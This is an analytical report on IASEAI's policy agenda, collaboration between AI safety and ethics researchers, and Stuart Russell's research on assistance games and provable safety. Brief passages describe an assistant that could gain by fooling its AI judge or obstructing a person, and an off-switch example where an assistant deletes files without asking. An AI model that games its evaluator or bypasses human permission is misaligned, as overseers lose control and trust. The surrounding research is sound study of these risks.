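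At the end, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action to lawmakers, academics and the public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists three of its demands: the world should recognize the significance of new developments in AI, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and spend more public money on research. In the call, IASEAI also recommended international cooperation and binding safety standards.

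Most of these demands were not new. Russell had asked the Senate for research money, standards and an international body in 2023, and the pause letter had asked for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The demands were broad enough for anyone from either field to accept, so they are little evidence of who influenced whom. Russell's own comment on the call was more pointed. He said that the development of highly capable AI would probably be the biggest event in human history, and that the world had to make sure it was not the last.

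The mission behind the call retains some of the research program's language. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, IASEAI wanted to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* gives the mission without the word "guaranteed", and Russell also left it out in February 2026. People probably shorten the sentence when they introduce the association to strangers. The omission does not seem to be a retreat from provable safety, since FLI's grant record of July 2026 still has the old wording and CDAC Network describes one half of the association's strategy as the technical foundations of "provably safe and ethical AI".

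### The priorities for 2026

By January 2026 the Council had narrowed about 50 proposals to goals in four areas: community, research, policy and education. Stellar Moments' unofficial summary of the January webinar lists five policy priorities, which are specific enough to compare with Russell's earlier requests.

The first is a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a human. McElhinney chairs a working group on a related but wider right, to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about oneself. The difference matters in humanitarian work. If an aid agency uses a model to decide which families get food, a rejected family may never talk to the model, so a rule that chatbots must identify themselves would not help. Under the wider right, the family would learn that a model was involved and so have something to challenge.

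The second priority is privacy. AI companies would have to keep people's conversations confidential and could not train on them. This demand doesn't come from the mathematics of assistance games, and it conflicts slightly with them, because the machine in an assistance game learns what people want from what they do. The two are compatible if a machine learns about its own user and passes nothing on to the company.

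The association's third demand is for limits on lethal autonomous weapons. It is considering a binding principle for its members, modeled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. Such a rule needs no treaty or legislation, which makes it attractive when governments won't act. But it would be easier to evade than the medical rule, because a doctor needs a license to practice, while an engineer could leave IASEAI and keep building weapons.

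The fourth priority is to require proof, before an AI system is released, that it will not cross behavioral red lines such as self-replicating, giving advice on bioweapons or impersonating humans. The fifth is to stop AI systems from making children emotionally dependent on them.

The association is also seeking liaison status with the standards body ISO and accreditation at the United Nations and UNESCO, and it plans to set up regional chapters.

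### The demands before and after

| Demand | Russell in 2023 | IASEAI in 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to know one is dealing with a machine | Yes | Yes; a working group also covers decisions about people | Old, widened |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on algorithms that can decide to kill | Limits, perhaps with a binding rule for members | Old, perhaps softened |
| Behavioral red lines | Withdrawal after a violation (July), proof before release (December) | Proof before release | Old |
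| Public money for research | Yes | Yes, in the 2025 call | Old |
| International coordination | A new body | Cooperation, and a role in existing bodies | Old, softened |
| Privacy of conversations | Not among his requests | Yes | New |
| No emotional dependency in children | Not among his requests | Yes | New |
| Precise definitions of fairness and representative data | Yes | Not a 2026 priority | Left out |
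| Licensing, registration and a US agency | Yes | Not a 2026 priority | Left out |
| Shutdown mechanism, content labels, access for researchers | Yes | Not a 2026 priority | Left out |
| Hardware that checks proofs | Yes | Not a 2026 priority | Left out, but Russell still wants it |

Three of the five priorities are older than the coalition: the right to know, autonomous weapons and red lines. The red lines have hardly changed since December 2023, but the examples have. Impersonating humans is a new example, and the webinar's examples do not include defamation or breaking into computers.

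Fairness is missing from the five priorities, which is surprising because Russell had raised it on his own in 2023 and a coalition with AI ethics researchers should have made it more prominent. He was still interested in it. When a member asked about cultural differences at the webinar, he used the example of life insurance, where some countries let companies charge men and women of the same age and health different prices and others don't. He said of the EU's requirement that datasets be representative, "I don't think anyone knows what that means."

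His example suggests why a worldwide association might leave fairness out. Members from many countries can agree that a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, but they would struggle to agree on a definition of a fair price. The priority list may therefore reflect what a large and varied Council could agree on quickly.

The "Stochastic Parrots" statement raised other concerns in 2023, such as disclosure of training data, exploited workers and the concentration of power. None of them is a separate IASEAI priority for 2026. The privacy demand comes closest, since the statement objected to companies taking data on a massive scale. But the statement was mostly about the text and images companies collect to build models, while IASEAI's demand is about what users type into them afterward.

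The list shows what the Council considered most urgent or most achievable, but because it is short, an omission doesn't mean that the Council rejected a demand. Russell, the association's president, went further in his own demands. At the same webinar he argued for liability and for hardware that checks proofs, and in October he asked for state certification of new models.

### Products, politics and polls

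The change in how people used chatbots explains the two new demands more simply than the coalition does. When Russell testified in July 2023, ChatGPT was less than eight months old. By 2026 many children were confiding in chatbots, and adults were telling chatbots things they would once have told a doctor or a friend. In 2025 the organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had already cited cases of delusion involving AI. Any organization concerned with AI would have had reason to add rules on children and private conversations, whoever its allies were.

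Russell's theory would also have led him to the rule on children. A companion app that maximizes the time users spend with it has a fixed objective, and making a lonely child dependent on it is an effective way to meet that objective. He had made much the same argument about social media for years. When he introduced the association in New Delhi in February 2026, he named psychological damage to the next generation and the loss of human control among the harms that cross borders.

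The 2024 US election explains other parts of the change. It made Russell's requests to Congress much less realistic, though it can't explain the founding of IASEAI, whose steering committee was at work six months earlier. Russell told the webinar that the US government was deregulating at home and putting economic pressure on other countries to do the same. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, days after IASEAI's first conference, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's pledges, and Vice President JD Vance warned that overregulation could "strangle" AI. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* concluded that political momentum had waned in the main hall while side events made progress on research.

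In those circumstances, a campaigner would look for routes that avoid Washington, such as standards bodies, UN agencies and rules for an association's own members, as IASEAI is doing. But a global association would have had little reason to ask for a US agency even if the election had gone the other way. The change of audience and the change of government would each explain the omissions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

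Public opinion is a third possible reason for IASEAI to prioritize child protection. Russell believes that IASEAI's position is much closer to most people's than the technology companies' is, and he cites polls showing concern about jobs, children and superintelligence. An association that wants to mobilize the public would naturally choose child protection. FLI's allies published a poll in support of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which 80 percent of American voters preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge and protects children and privacy, and 10 percent preferred fast progress with few heavy rules. Advocates wrote both options, and the first combined so many attractive promises that one can't tell which of them people liked. The declaration appeared about five weeks after the webinar on IASEAI's priorities, so the poll may confirm the Council's political judgment but probably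 did not shape it.

The poll shows that FLI's newer agenda adds children and privacy, as IASEAI's does. FLI may have influenced the association, which it funds, or the association may have influenced FLI, or both may have reacted to the same products. The last seems most likely, given how many people were using chatbots by then.

The coalition probably had its clearest effect on the right to know. Russell asked in 2023 that people be told when they were dealing with a machine, and a humanitarian organization has since extended the idea to decisions that people never see. Child protection may have a similar history, because Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance sits on the Community Committee. McElhinney and Steele both come from civil society rather than academic AI ethics, so if allies did change the agenda, they may not be the ones that people who remember the 2023 quarrel would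 expect. The 50 original proposals, with the names of those who made them, would be much better evidence of who shaped the agenda than any comparison of lists.

### Does a broad agenda weaken the warning about extinction?

Some people who worry mainly about extinction dislike this breadth. When the red lines campaign left out the word "extinction" in 2025, a reader on LessWrong complained. These critics worry that lawmakers, who have limited time, will pick the easiest items from a long list. Lawmakers could require chatbots to identify themselves, announce that they have dealt with AI safety, and leave the hard question of control alone. The public may also conclude that extinction and data privacy are about equally serious if it hears about them together.

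This argument reverses the distraction argument, since extinction is now the issue said to be losing attention. Some of FLI's defenders answered the original argument by denying that attention is zero-sum. Anyone who gave that answer can't easily complain about dilution.

The laws passed so far partly fit the worry. The EU and California have adopted versions of the right to know, while no government requires proof that a system will stay within red lines. But the EU's rule is older than the coalition, and a requirement to prove compliance would be hard to pass in any legislature, even if a campaign asked for nothing else.

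Defenders of a broad agenda usually reply that it wins allies. In March 2026, AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* described a coalition of Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 34 principles under five themes. Few of them would have joined a campaign about extinction alone, but they may do little for the principles they care less about. A teachers' union that signs because of children and jobs, for example, may not use its influence to address self-replicating software.

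The New Delhi panel that IASEAI co-hosted offers somewhat better evidence. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, began with online fraud, deepfakes, and harm to children and older people. He then argued that standards remain "strong on paper" unless an agency can enforce them, and that the agency needs experts who can prepare for the next generation of technology. Josephine Teo, his counterpart in Singapore, named IASEAI among the international efforts that countries can't do without. She was a guest of the organizers, so her praise may partly reflect politeness. Still, both ministers were interested in institutions that a campaign against human extinction would also need.

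An agency set up to deal with scams won't necessarily be able to judge whether an AI system might copy itself or escape control. It would need different staff and the legal power to keep a product off the market. A broad coalition helps reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the first rules it wins give regulators such powers, and a duty to label chatbots gives them few.

Russell still warns of human extinction in his own speeches. A week before the second conference, he accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. That same month he told an NDTV summit that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Regulators using this approach could work from a long list of harms without treating them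 as equally serious, because they would tolerate far less risk of extinction than of an occasional impersonation. However, the association's published priorities give no such levels, and someone who read only the list would not learn that its president considers one of the dangers incomparably worse than the others.

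## How far AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together

IASEAI's committees show that some AI safety and AI ethics researchers can agree on policy. Co-authorship is a good measure of whether they also do research together, because writing a paper takes months and usually requires people to agree on a problem and a method. If the coalition changed researchers' priorities as well as their message, joint papers are one place the change should appear.

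### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three on AI ethics or secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442.

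The keywords also determined each paper's label. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics. The other 609, or 9.5 percent, matched both lists and counted as mixed.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay within one field. Two researchers are linked if they have written a paper together. Suppose three safety researchers have all written with one another, two ethics researchers have written with each other, and one safety researcher has also written with one ethics researcher. Four of these five links stay within a field, so overall homophily is 80 percent. It is 75 percent for safety, where three of four links stay within the field, and 50 percent for ethics, where one of two does. The overall figure is higher than either because the link between the fields is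 included in both fields' figures but counted only once in the total.

Roytburg and Miller calculated homophily for authors and also for papers, which have a link if they share an author.

| Network | Overall | Links involving safety | Links involving ethics | Overall, if links ignored field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% | about 51% |
| Papers | 71.2% | 46.5% | 61.6% | about 52% |

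The last column follows from the other three. For example, safety authors account for about 55 percent of the ends of co-authorship links and ethics authors for 45 percent. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links (0.55² + 0.45²) would connect two authors in the same field.

Authors are much more likely than chance would predict to write with people in their own field, a pattern called homophily. The papers look less divided, with more than half of the links that involve a safety paper leading to an ethics paper, because some authors publish in both fields with different colleagues. Many of these authors are prolific. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected people from the author network, homophily rose to 90.7 percent.

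### Half the authors are mixed

Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper from the network. Of the remaining 4,564, they classified 1,233 as purely safety, 1,003 as purely ethics and 2,328, or 51 percent, as mixed. It seems odd that half the authors are mixed when 83.1 percent of links stay within one field.

An author counts as purely safety or purely ethics if all their papers match only that field's keywords. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, since it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. If Roytburg and Miller had counted only links between pure authors, homophily would have been 100 percent.

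The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation assigned to one field or the other, presumably by which keywords were more common in their papers. The published percentages support this explanation. For every 1,000 links between safety authors, the percentages for the two fields imply 773 links between ethics authors and 361 across the fields. That gives an overall homophily of 1,773 out of 2,134, or 83.1 percent, with no links left over for a third group.

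Roytburg and Miller's result shows that about five in six collaborations are between people who lean the same way, towards safety or towards ethics, many of whom have done some work that touches the other field. Roytburg and Miller describe over four in five collaborations as being between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That description is too strong, because two co-authors whose papers each match nine safety keywords and one ethics keyword would both count as safety researchers.

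The keywords are also imprecise. In a test on papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the safety list had a false positive rate of 41.3 percent and the ethics list 56 percent. The language model then removed most irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of two human annotators more than 90 percent of the time, but it did not correct the labels of the papers that remained. Because "testing", "validation" and "explainability" are safety keywords, a study of how to explain loan decisions to rejected applicants could count as safety, and a fairness study that mentions testing could count as mixed.

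Some work is hard to classify as either AI ethics or AI safety. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that dividing the debate into these two camps is inaccurate and encourages conflict between them. Stuart Russell's own writing illustrates the difficulty. When Roytburg and Miller describe the AI ethics tradition, one of the works they cite on accountability is a 2025 article on regulation that Russell and Mark Nitzberg co-wrote. Both are leading figures in an AI safety program, so safety researchers can evidently write something that passes for AI ethics without an ethics researcher as a co-author.

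### The significance tests

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two kinds of simulation, running each 1,000 times. In the first, they kept the network as it was and assigned the safety and ethics labels to authors at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom each author was linked to. Far fewer than 1 percent of the simulations of either kind produced higher homophily than the real network.

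This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that researchers avoid the other field. Authors are labeled using the same papers that link them, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Suppose two authors write three papers each, one of them jointly, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. They will lean the same way 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, because the joint paper counts for both. The simulations remove this effect, so the real network would look divided by comparison even if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then relabel the authors. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 51 and 83 percent reflects a real divide.

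The tests do more damage to another of the study's main claims. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 percent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 percent of authors, roughly 230 people.

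When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random, the figure was 86.4 percent instead of 88.1 percent, a statistically significant but very small difference. A few prolific people hold this network together and would connect almost any two groups within it. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because the figure fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent when they removed the 200 best-connected authors. With random labels it fell slightly more, from 86.4 to 47.5 percent. The whole network therefore seems to be fragile, not the connections between safety and ethics in particular.

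Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors connects.

| Length of chain | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the researchers had been labeled safety or ethics at random, five links would have connected 21.5 percent of safety–ethics pairs, so the two fields are farther apart than they would be by chance. But five links connect an even smaller share of pairs within ethics. AI ethics draws on law, philosophy, social science and computer science, and many of its researchers may be about as far from one another as they are from AI safety researchers.

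### A baseline from before the coalition

The study can't measure the effect of IASEAI, which has existed only since November 2024. Of the 6,442 papers, 5,167 date from 2020 to 2024 and 1,275 from 2025. Researchers must have begun many of the 2025 papers before the association existed. Two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, had not yet published their 2025 proceedings in the archives that Roytburg and Miller used.

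The results are still useful as a baseline. Researchers could apply the same method to papers from 2026 to 2028 to see whether homophily has fallen. The association would not necessarily have caused a fall, since chatbots have given both fields the same products to study.

Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints, papers that researchers post online before or instead of peer review, to avoid unreviewed work and double counting. This probably affects AI safety more than AI ethics. AI ethics has two large conferences of its own, which supplied 1,349 of the papers, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it and that its researchers often discuss new results in preprints and blog posts. The study overstates the divide if those preprints include joint work with ethics researchers, but understates it if safety researchers mostly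 write them with one another.

Co-authorship data also leave out other kinds of cooperation. Margaret Mitchell's work on an IASEAI committee would not create a link in this network, and neither would a safety paper that leads an ethics researcher to change a method.

### IASEAI's 2026 proceedings

The 58 papers that IASEAI published in July 2026 from its second conference provide more direct evidence. They are arranged alphabetically by first author, and the table below classifies 25 consecutive papers, from Li to Scher. These should be reasonably representative of all 58, since alphabetical order has little to do with subject.

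A paper's title determines its category. A paper counts as safety if its title is about keeping AI systems reliable or under control, or about preventing a catastrophe. It counts as ethics if its title is about fairness, privacy, rights, representation, accountability, or harm from systems in use. It counts as both if its title fits both descriptions, and as neither if it fits neither.

| Class | Number | Subjects |
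|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | Approval of safe AI; coordination between frontier safety policies; cascading effects in safety evaluations; reinforcement learning with safety filters; fine-tuning that weakens safeguards; guardrails based on control theory; stealth and situational awareness in frontier models; rare cases in autonomous driving; a treaty on superintelligence |
| Ethics | 7 | Privacy in language models (two papers); legal protection under the EU's AI Act; an index of AI pluralism; opacity in mental health support; AI companies' environmental claims; bias in multimodal content |
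| Both | 4 | Social and technical problems in risk assessment; safety evaluations of chatbots' replies to users with psychosis; uncertainty and fairness in recommender systems; Roytburg and Miller's study |
| Neither | 5 | Which tasks people want robots to do; complications of diabetes; data centers outside the United States; benchmarks for public agencies; American attitudes to AI governance |

Four of the 25 papers combine the fields, and one of the four is a study of the division between them. A few of these classifications are debatable, because a title may not show everything a paper covers. For example, the paper on cascading effects may well discuss social harms. With a sample this small, the share of combined papers in the whole volume could plausibly be anywhere from under a tenth to about a third, so it may be no higher than the 9.5 percent that Roytburg and Miller found at other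 conferences, although they used a different rule to classify papers.

The volume includes work from both fields but little that combines them. Aaron Scher and three colleagues propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, while Amanda Potasznik compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. These subjects correspond to the two sides of the 2023 dispute over the pause letter. Neither paper's title refers to the other's subject, and the two papers have no authors in common. Only Duy P. Nguyen and Jaime Fernández Fisac wrote more than one of the volume's 25 papers, and both of theirs are about safety.

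The paper on psychosis most clearly combines the two fields. May Lynn Reese and colleagues use language models as judges to evaluate how safely other models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. The paper applies large-scale model testing, which is typical of AI safety, to a typical concern of AI ethics, harm to vulnerable users of existing products. Russell mentioned this harm, among others, in court in May 2026.

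Publishing both kinds of work together still has some value, because a safety researcher who opens the volume for the treaty may notice the study of environmental claims. But Roytburg and Miller point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to separate safety and ethics into different tracks. They want the association to create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests, such as whether a model can resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. Requiring coauthorship would raise the number of joint papers, though some authors might add a colleague from the other field just to qualify.

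### Shared problems and different aims

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers to examine whether researchers in the two fields work on the same problems even when they don't write together. The AI ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences since 2018, and the AI safety papers came from an earlier survey and from 35 laboratories and other groups, including CHAI. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy, sometimes choosing from the other field's list.

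Researchers have found seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics study, and several shared approaches to reducing them. The two fields often study these risks for different reasons.

| Shared problem | Main interest in AI ethics | Main interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can use, and accountability after a failure | Understanding a model's internal workings in order to prevent a failure |
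| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Misuse, weak performance and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Data that change after training | Whether a fair system stays fair | Whether a system's performance declines |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, illegal content and accountability | What models memorize and how well they generalize |
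| Learning human values | Finding out what different people value | Inferring goals from people's behavior or feedback |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Safety researchers rarely study the environmental effects of AI on poorer communities, algorithms that manage workers, data collection without consent, or people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Ethics researchers rarely study machines that tamper with their own reward, systems that improve themselves repeatedly, collusion between AI agents, or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in designing or evaluating it, which safety researchers almost never do.

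Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. The list of shared problems partly supports this view, but a shared topic doesn't always lead to shared research. Two researchers studying explanations may need different experiments if one wants to help a rejected loan applicant and the other wants to detect deception inside a model. One person assigned the categories in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, so some of the overlap they found may also depend on how broadly that person interpreted each category.

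Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers in the two fields have become more similar over time. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. Safety papers had moved toward the average ethics paper, but ethics papers had not moved toward safety in the same way. This fits the idea that safety researchers have taken up ethical concerns, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. They stopped collecting papers in July 2025, five months after IASEAI's first conference, so the association can't explain a trend that developed over several years.

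For provably beneficial AI, the most promising overlap is the last one in the table, learning human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it perhaps the most striking methodological overlap between the fields, and the machine in an assistance game also has to learn human values. One of the program's unsolved problems is that people's preferences conflict. According to the mapping, almost only ethics researchers address the risks of failing to understand such conflicts. The proponents therefore have both a scientific and a political reason to work with ethics researchers.

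## Whether the technical research continued

Stuart Russell published technical papers at a faster rate after 2022, which suggests that he had not given up research for advocacy. His name is on 37 technical papers that first appeared in the three years from 2023 to 2025, compared with 35 in the four years before.

### Russell's papers

These figures are based on the entries listed on *Stuart Russell 0001*, a page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Each work counts once, in the year its first version appeared. General overviews and papers on AI's social effects, risks or regulation count as policy, and other research papers count as technical. The count leaves out textbooks and a biographical chapter. The third column gives the number of technical papers whose titles mention assistance games, switching a machine off, preferences, human feedback, reward functions or reward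 learning. The fourth column counts only those on assistance games, including the off-switch game.

| Year | Technical | On preferences or rewards | On assistance games | Policy or overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 17 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Papers on preferences or rewards made up 29 percent of technical papers from 2019 to 2022 and 27 percent from 2023 to 2025. Assistance games disappeared from paper titles in 2021, two years before the pause letter, and returned in 2024, when Russell was campaigning hard, so advocacy can't explain their absence.

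The technical counts are fairly reliable, although two of the 2024 papers argue for a research direction instead of reporting results. The policy counts are too low because they omit articles such as the April 2024 one in *Science* on advanced agents and a 2023 one in *Nature* on AI weapons. They therefore can't show whether Russell wrote more about policy.

A name on a paper is also weak evidence of how much someone contributed to it. Russell was not the first author of any of the 72 technical papers, and in computer science the first author usually does most of the work. In 2019 he was already leaving most of the work to students and colleagues.

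The subjects of Russell's technical papers changed more than their number. None of the titles from 2019 to 2022 mentions language models, but five of the nine papers from 2025 study how such models reason or generalize. Russell criticizes these models as black boxes, and understanding them would help a regulator whether or not anyone ever builds an assistance game. The shift may not have been a deliberate change of strategy, though, since one researcher, Hanlin Zhu, co-wrote all five papers.

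### CHAI's publication list

CHAI's *Research* sorts the center's publications by subject, but the list stops in 2023. The table gives approximate counts of all entries and of those on two subjects. One is value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out people's goals from their behavior, and the other is ethics.

| Year | All entries | Value alignment | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
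| 2019 | 73 | 17 (23%) | 5 (7%) |
| 2020 | 82 | 19 (23%) | 3 (4%) |
| 2021 | 118 | 23 (19%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2022 | 266 | 30 (11%) | 6 (2%) |
| 2023 | 217 | 22 (10%) | 8 (4%) |

The number of entries on value alignment rose, but their share halved because the total grew much faster. Part of that growth came from many papers by affiliates on unrelated subjects, such as a model of how health education affects tungiasis, a parasitic skin disease. The list also contains duplicates and press interviews. It is good evidence that research on people's goals continued, but it is not a reliable guide to CHAI's priorities.

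In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) gives a narrower figure of 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the year to April 2023. He lists assistance games first among the center's research areas, although no title from 2021 to 2023 in CHAI's list mentions them. He describes this area as the study of how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, which is broad enough to cover much of the work on value alignment.

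### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it. The assistant doesn't see the plan and has to work out what to build by watching the person. Both players gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly and lose a point for a mistake.

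Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but they warned that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward in an assistance game removes this incentive.

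Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant in roughly the way companies begin training chatbots. It learned to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert human helper. The middle columns of the table come from tests with a simulated person, and the last column comes from tests with real players.

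| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the person | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

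This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals, but weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use. Chatbot training usually continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues left that stage out because it is hard to judge a single move in Minecraft.

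The result also depends on the simulated person used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues based this simulation on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Models that only tried to earn points built much faster than people, and models that only imitated people built too slowly. A combination of the two worked best. It completed 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people. Predicting how someone builds a house is much easier than predicting how they will respond to a machine that gives medical or political advice.

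The experiment does not prove that people are better off with the assistant. The network's estimates of the goal are approximate, and no theorem limits how wrong they can be. The evidence that this assistant helps comes from testing it, since the program's mathematics explains only why an ideal assistant would help.

Laidlaw and colleagues also describe how to train a language model this way. The moves would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and no reason to fool the simulated person, because the judge would be given the real goal. But it could still gain by fooling the judge. The person's welfare would then count only as far as the judge measured it correctly, which is the old problem of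 a misspecified objective.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch theorem assumes that the person can judge the proposed action. In 2024 Russell co-wrote two papers that drop the assumption that the person and the AI both see everything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, appears in dblp under that title and an earlier one, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* The other paper, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, is about assistants that interfere with what people observe.

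A small example shows why private information matters. An assistant could delete some old files to free up space. Only the person knows whether the files are still needed, and only the assistant knows whether there is a backup. Each is true half the time, independently of the other.

| | Backup | No backup |
|---|---|---|
| Files not needed | +10 | +10 |
| Files needed | +2 | −10 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person agrees to the deletion when the files aren't needed and refuses when they are, because deleting needed files is worth −4 points on average. This policy averages 5 points. If the assistant instead deletes the files without asking whenever there is a backup, and asks only when there isn't, the average rises to 5.5. The person therefore does better when the assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the person reasons correctly and the assistant has exactly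 the same goals.

The assistant could instead tell the person about the backup and let them decide, which also gives 5.5 points and keeps the person in control. That works if the person can understand and trust the report. When a machine knows far more than its user, the user might not be able to do either, and someone watching the machine bypass its off switch couldn't tell whether it was being helpful.

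### Proofs by another route

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Russell and 16 others posted in May 2024, tries to recover the guarantee without relying on an assistance game. David Dalrymple is the first author, and the others include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Joseph Halpern, one of CHAI's original co-investigators. FAR.AI's page on Russell describes the approach as combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks mathematically that the system meets the specification.

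This is much closer to Russell's policy proposals than AssistanceZero is, because it could supply the proof of compliance he wants from developers. But a safety specification, like a red line, doesn't require that anyone be better off.

The proof's guarantee also depends on the world model being right. Suppose a verifier shows that, under the model, the annual risk of a catastrophe is below one in 100 million, the limit Russell has suggested for extinction. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, and nothing is known about the risk in that case, the developer can only claim that the overall risk is below about 1 percent. To meet Russell's limit, the developer would also need to show that the chance of such an omission is below one in 100 million.

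Russell became interested in this route before his most intense advocacy. In October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CHAI held a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI with funding from the US National Science Foundation. According to Russell, its 51 participants included specialists in formal methods, programming languages, control theory and safety engineering. The aim was to produce a research agenda for building AI systems that people can verify.

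### Where the other proponents went

Most of the other proponents stayed in research. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Dragan went to Google DeepMind to lead safety work, where she is much closer to commercial products. The AssistanceZero paper still lists her at Berkeley. Of Russell's other early collaborators, Tom Griffiths kept studying human thought and Smitha Milli turned to the effects of social media algorithms. Most of Pieter Abbeel's 2023 papers in CHAI's list come under AI capabilities, on subjects such as robots and video generation.

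The four doctoral students who graduated from CHAI in the year to April 2023 took research jobs too. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Andrea Bajcsy to Carnegie Mellon, Paria Rashidinejad to a Berkeley laboratory, and Adam Gleave to FAR.AI, a new AI safety research company. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a co-author of early work on assistance games, was still publishing safety research in 2026.

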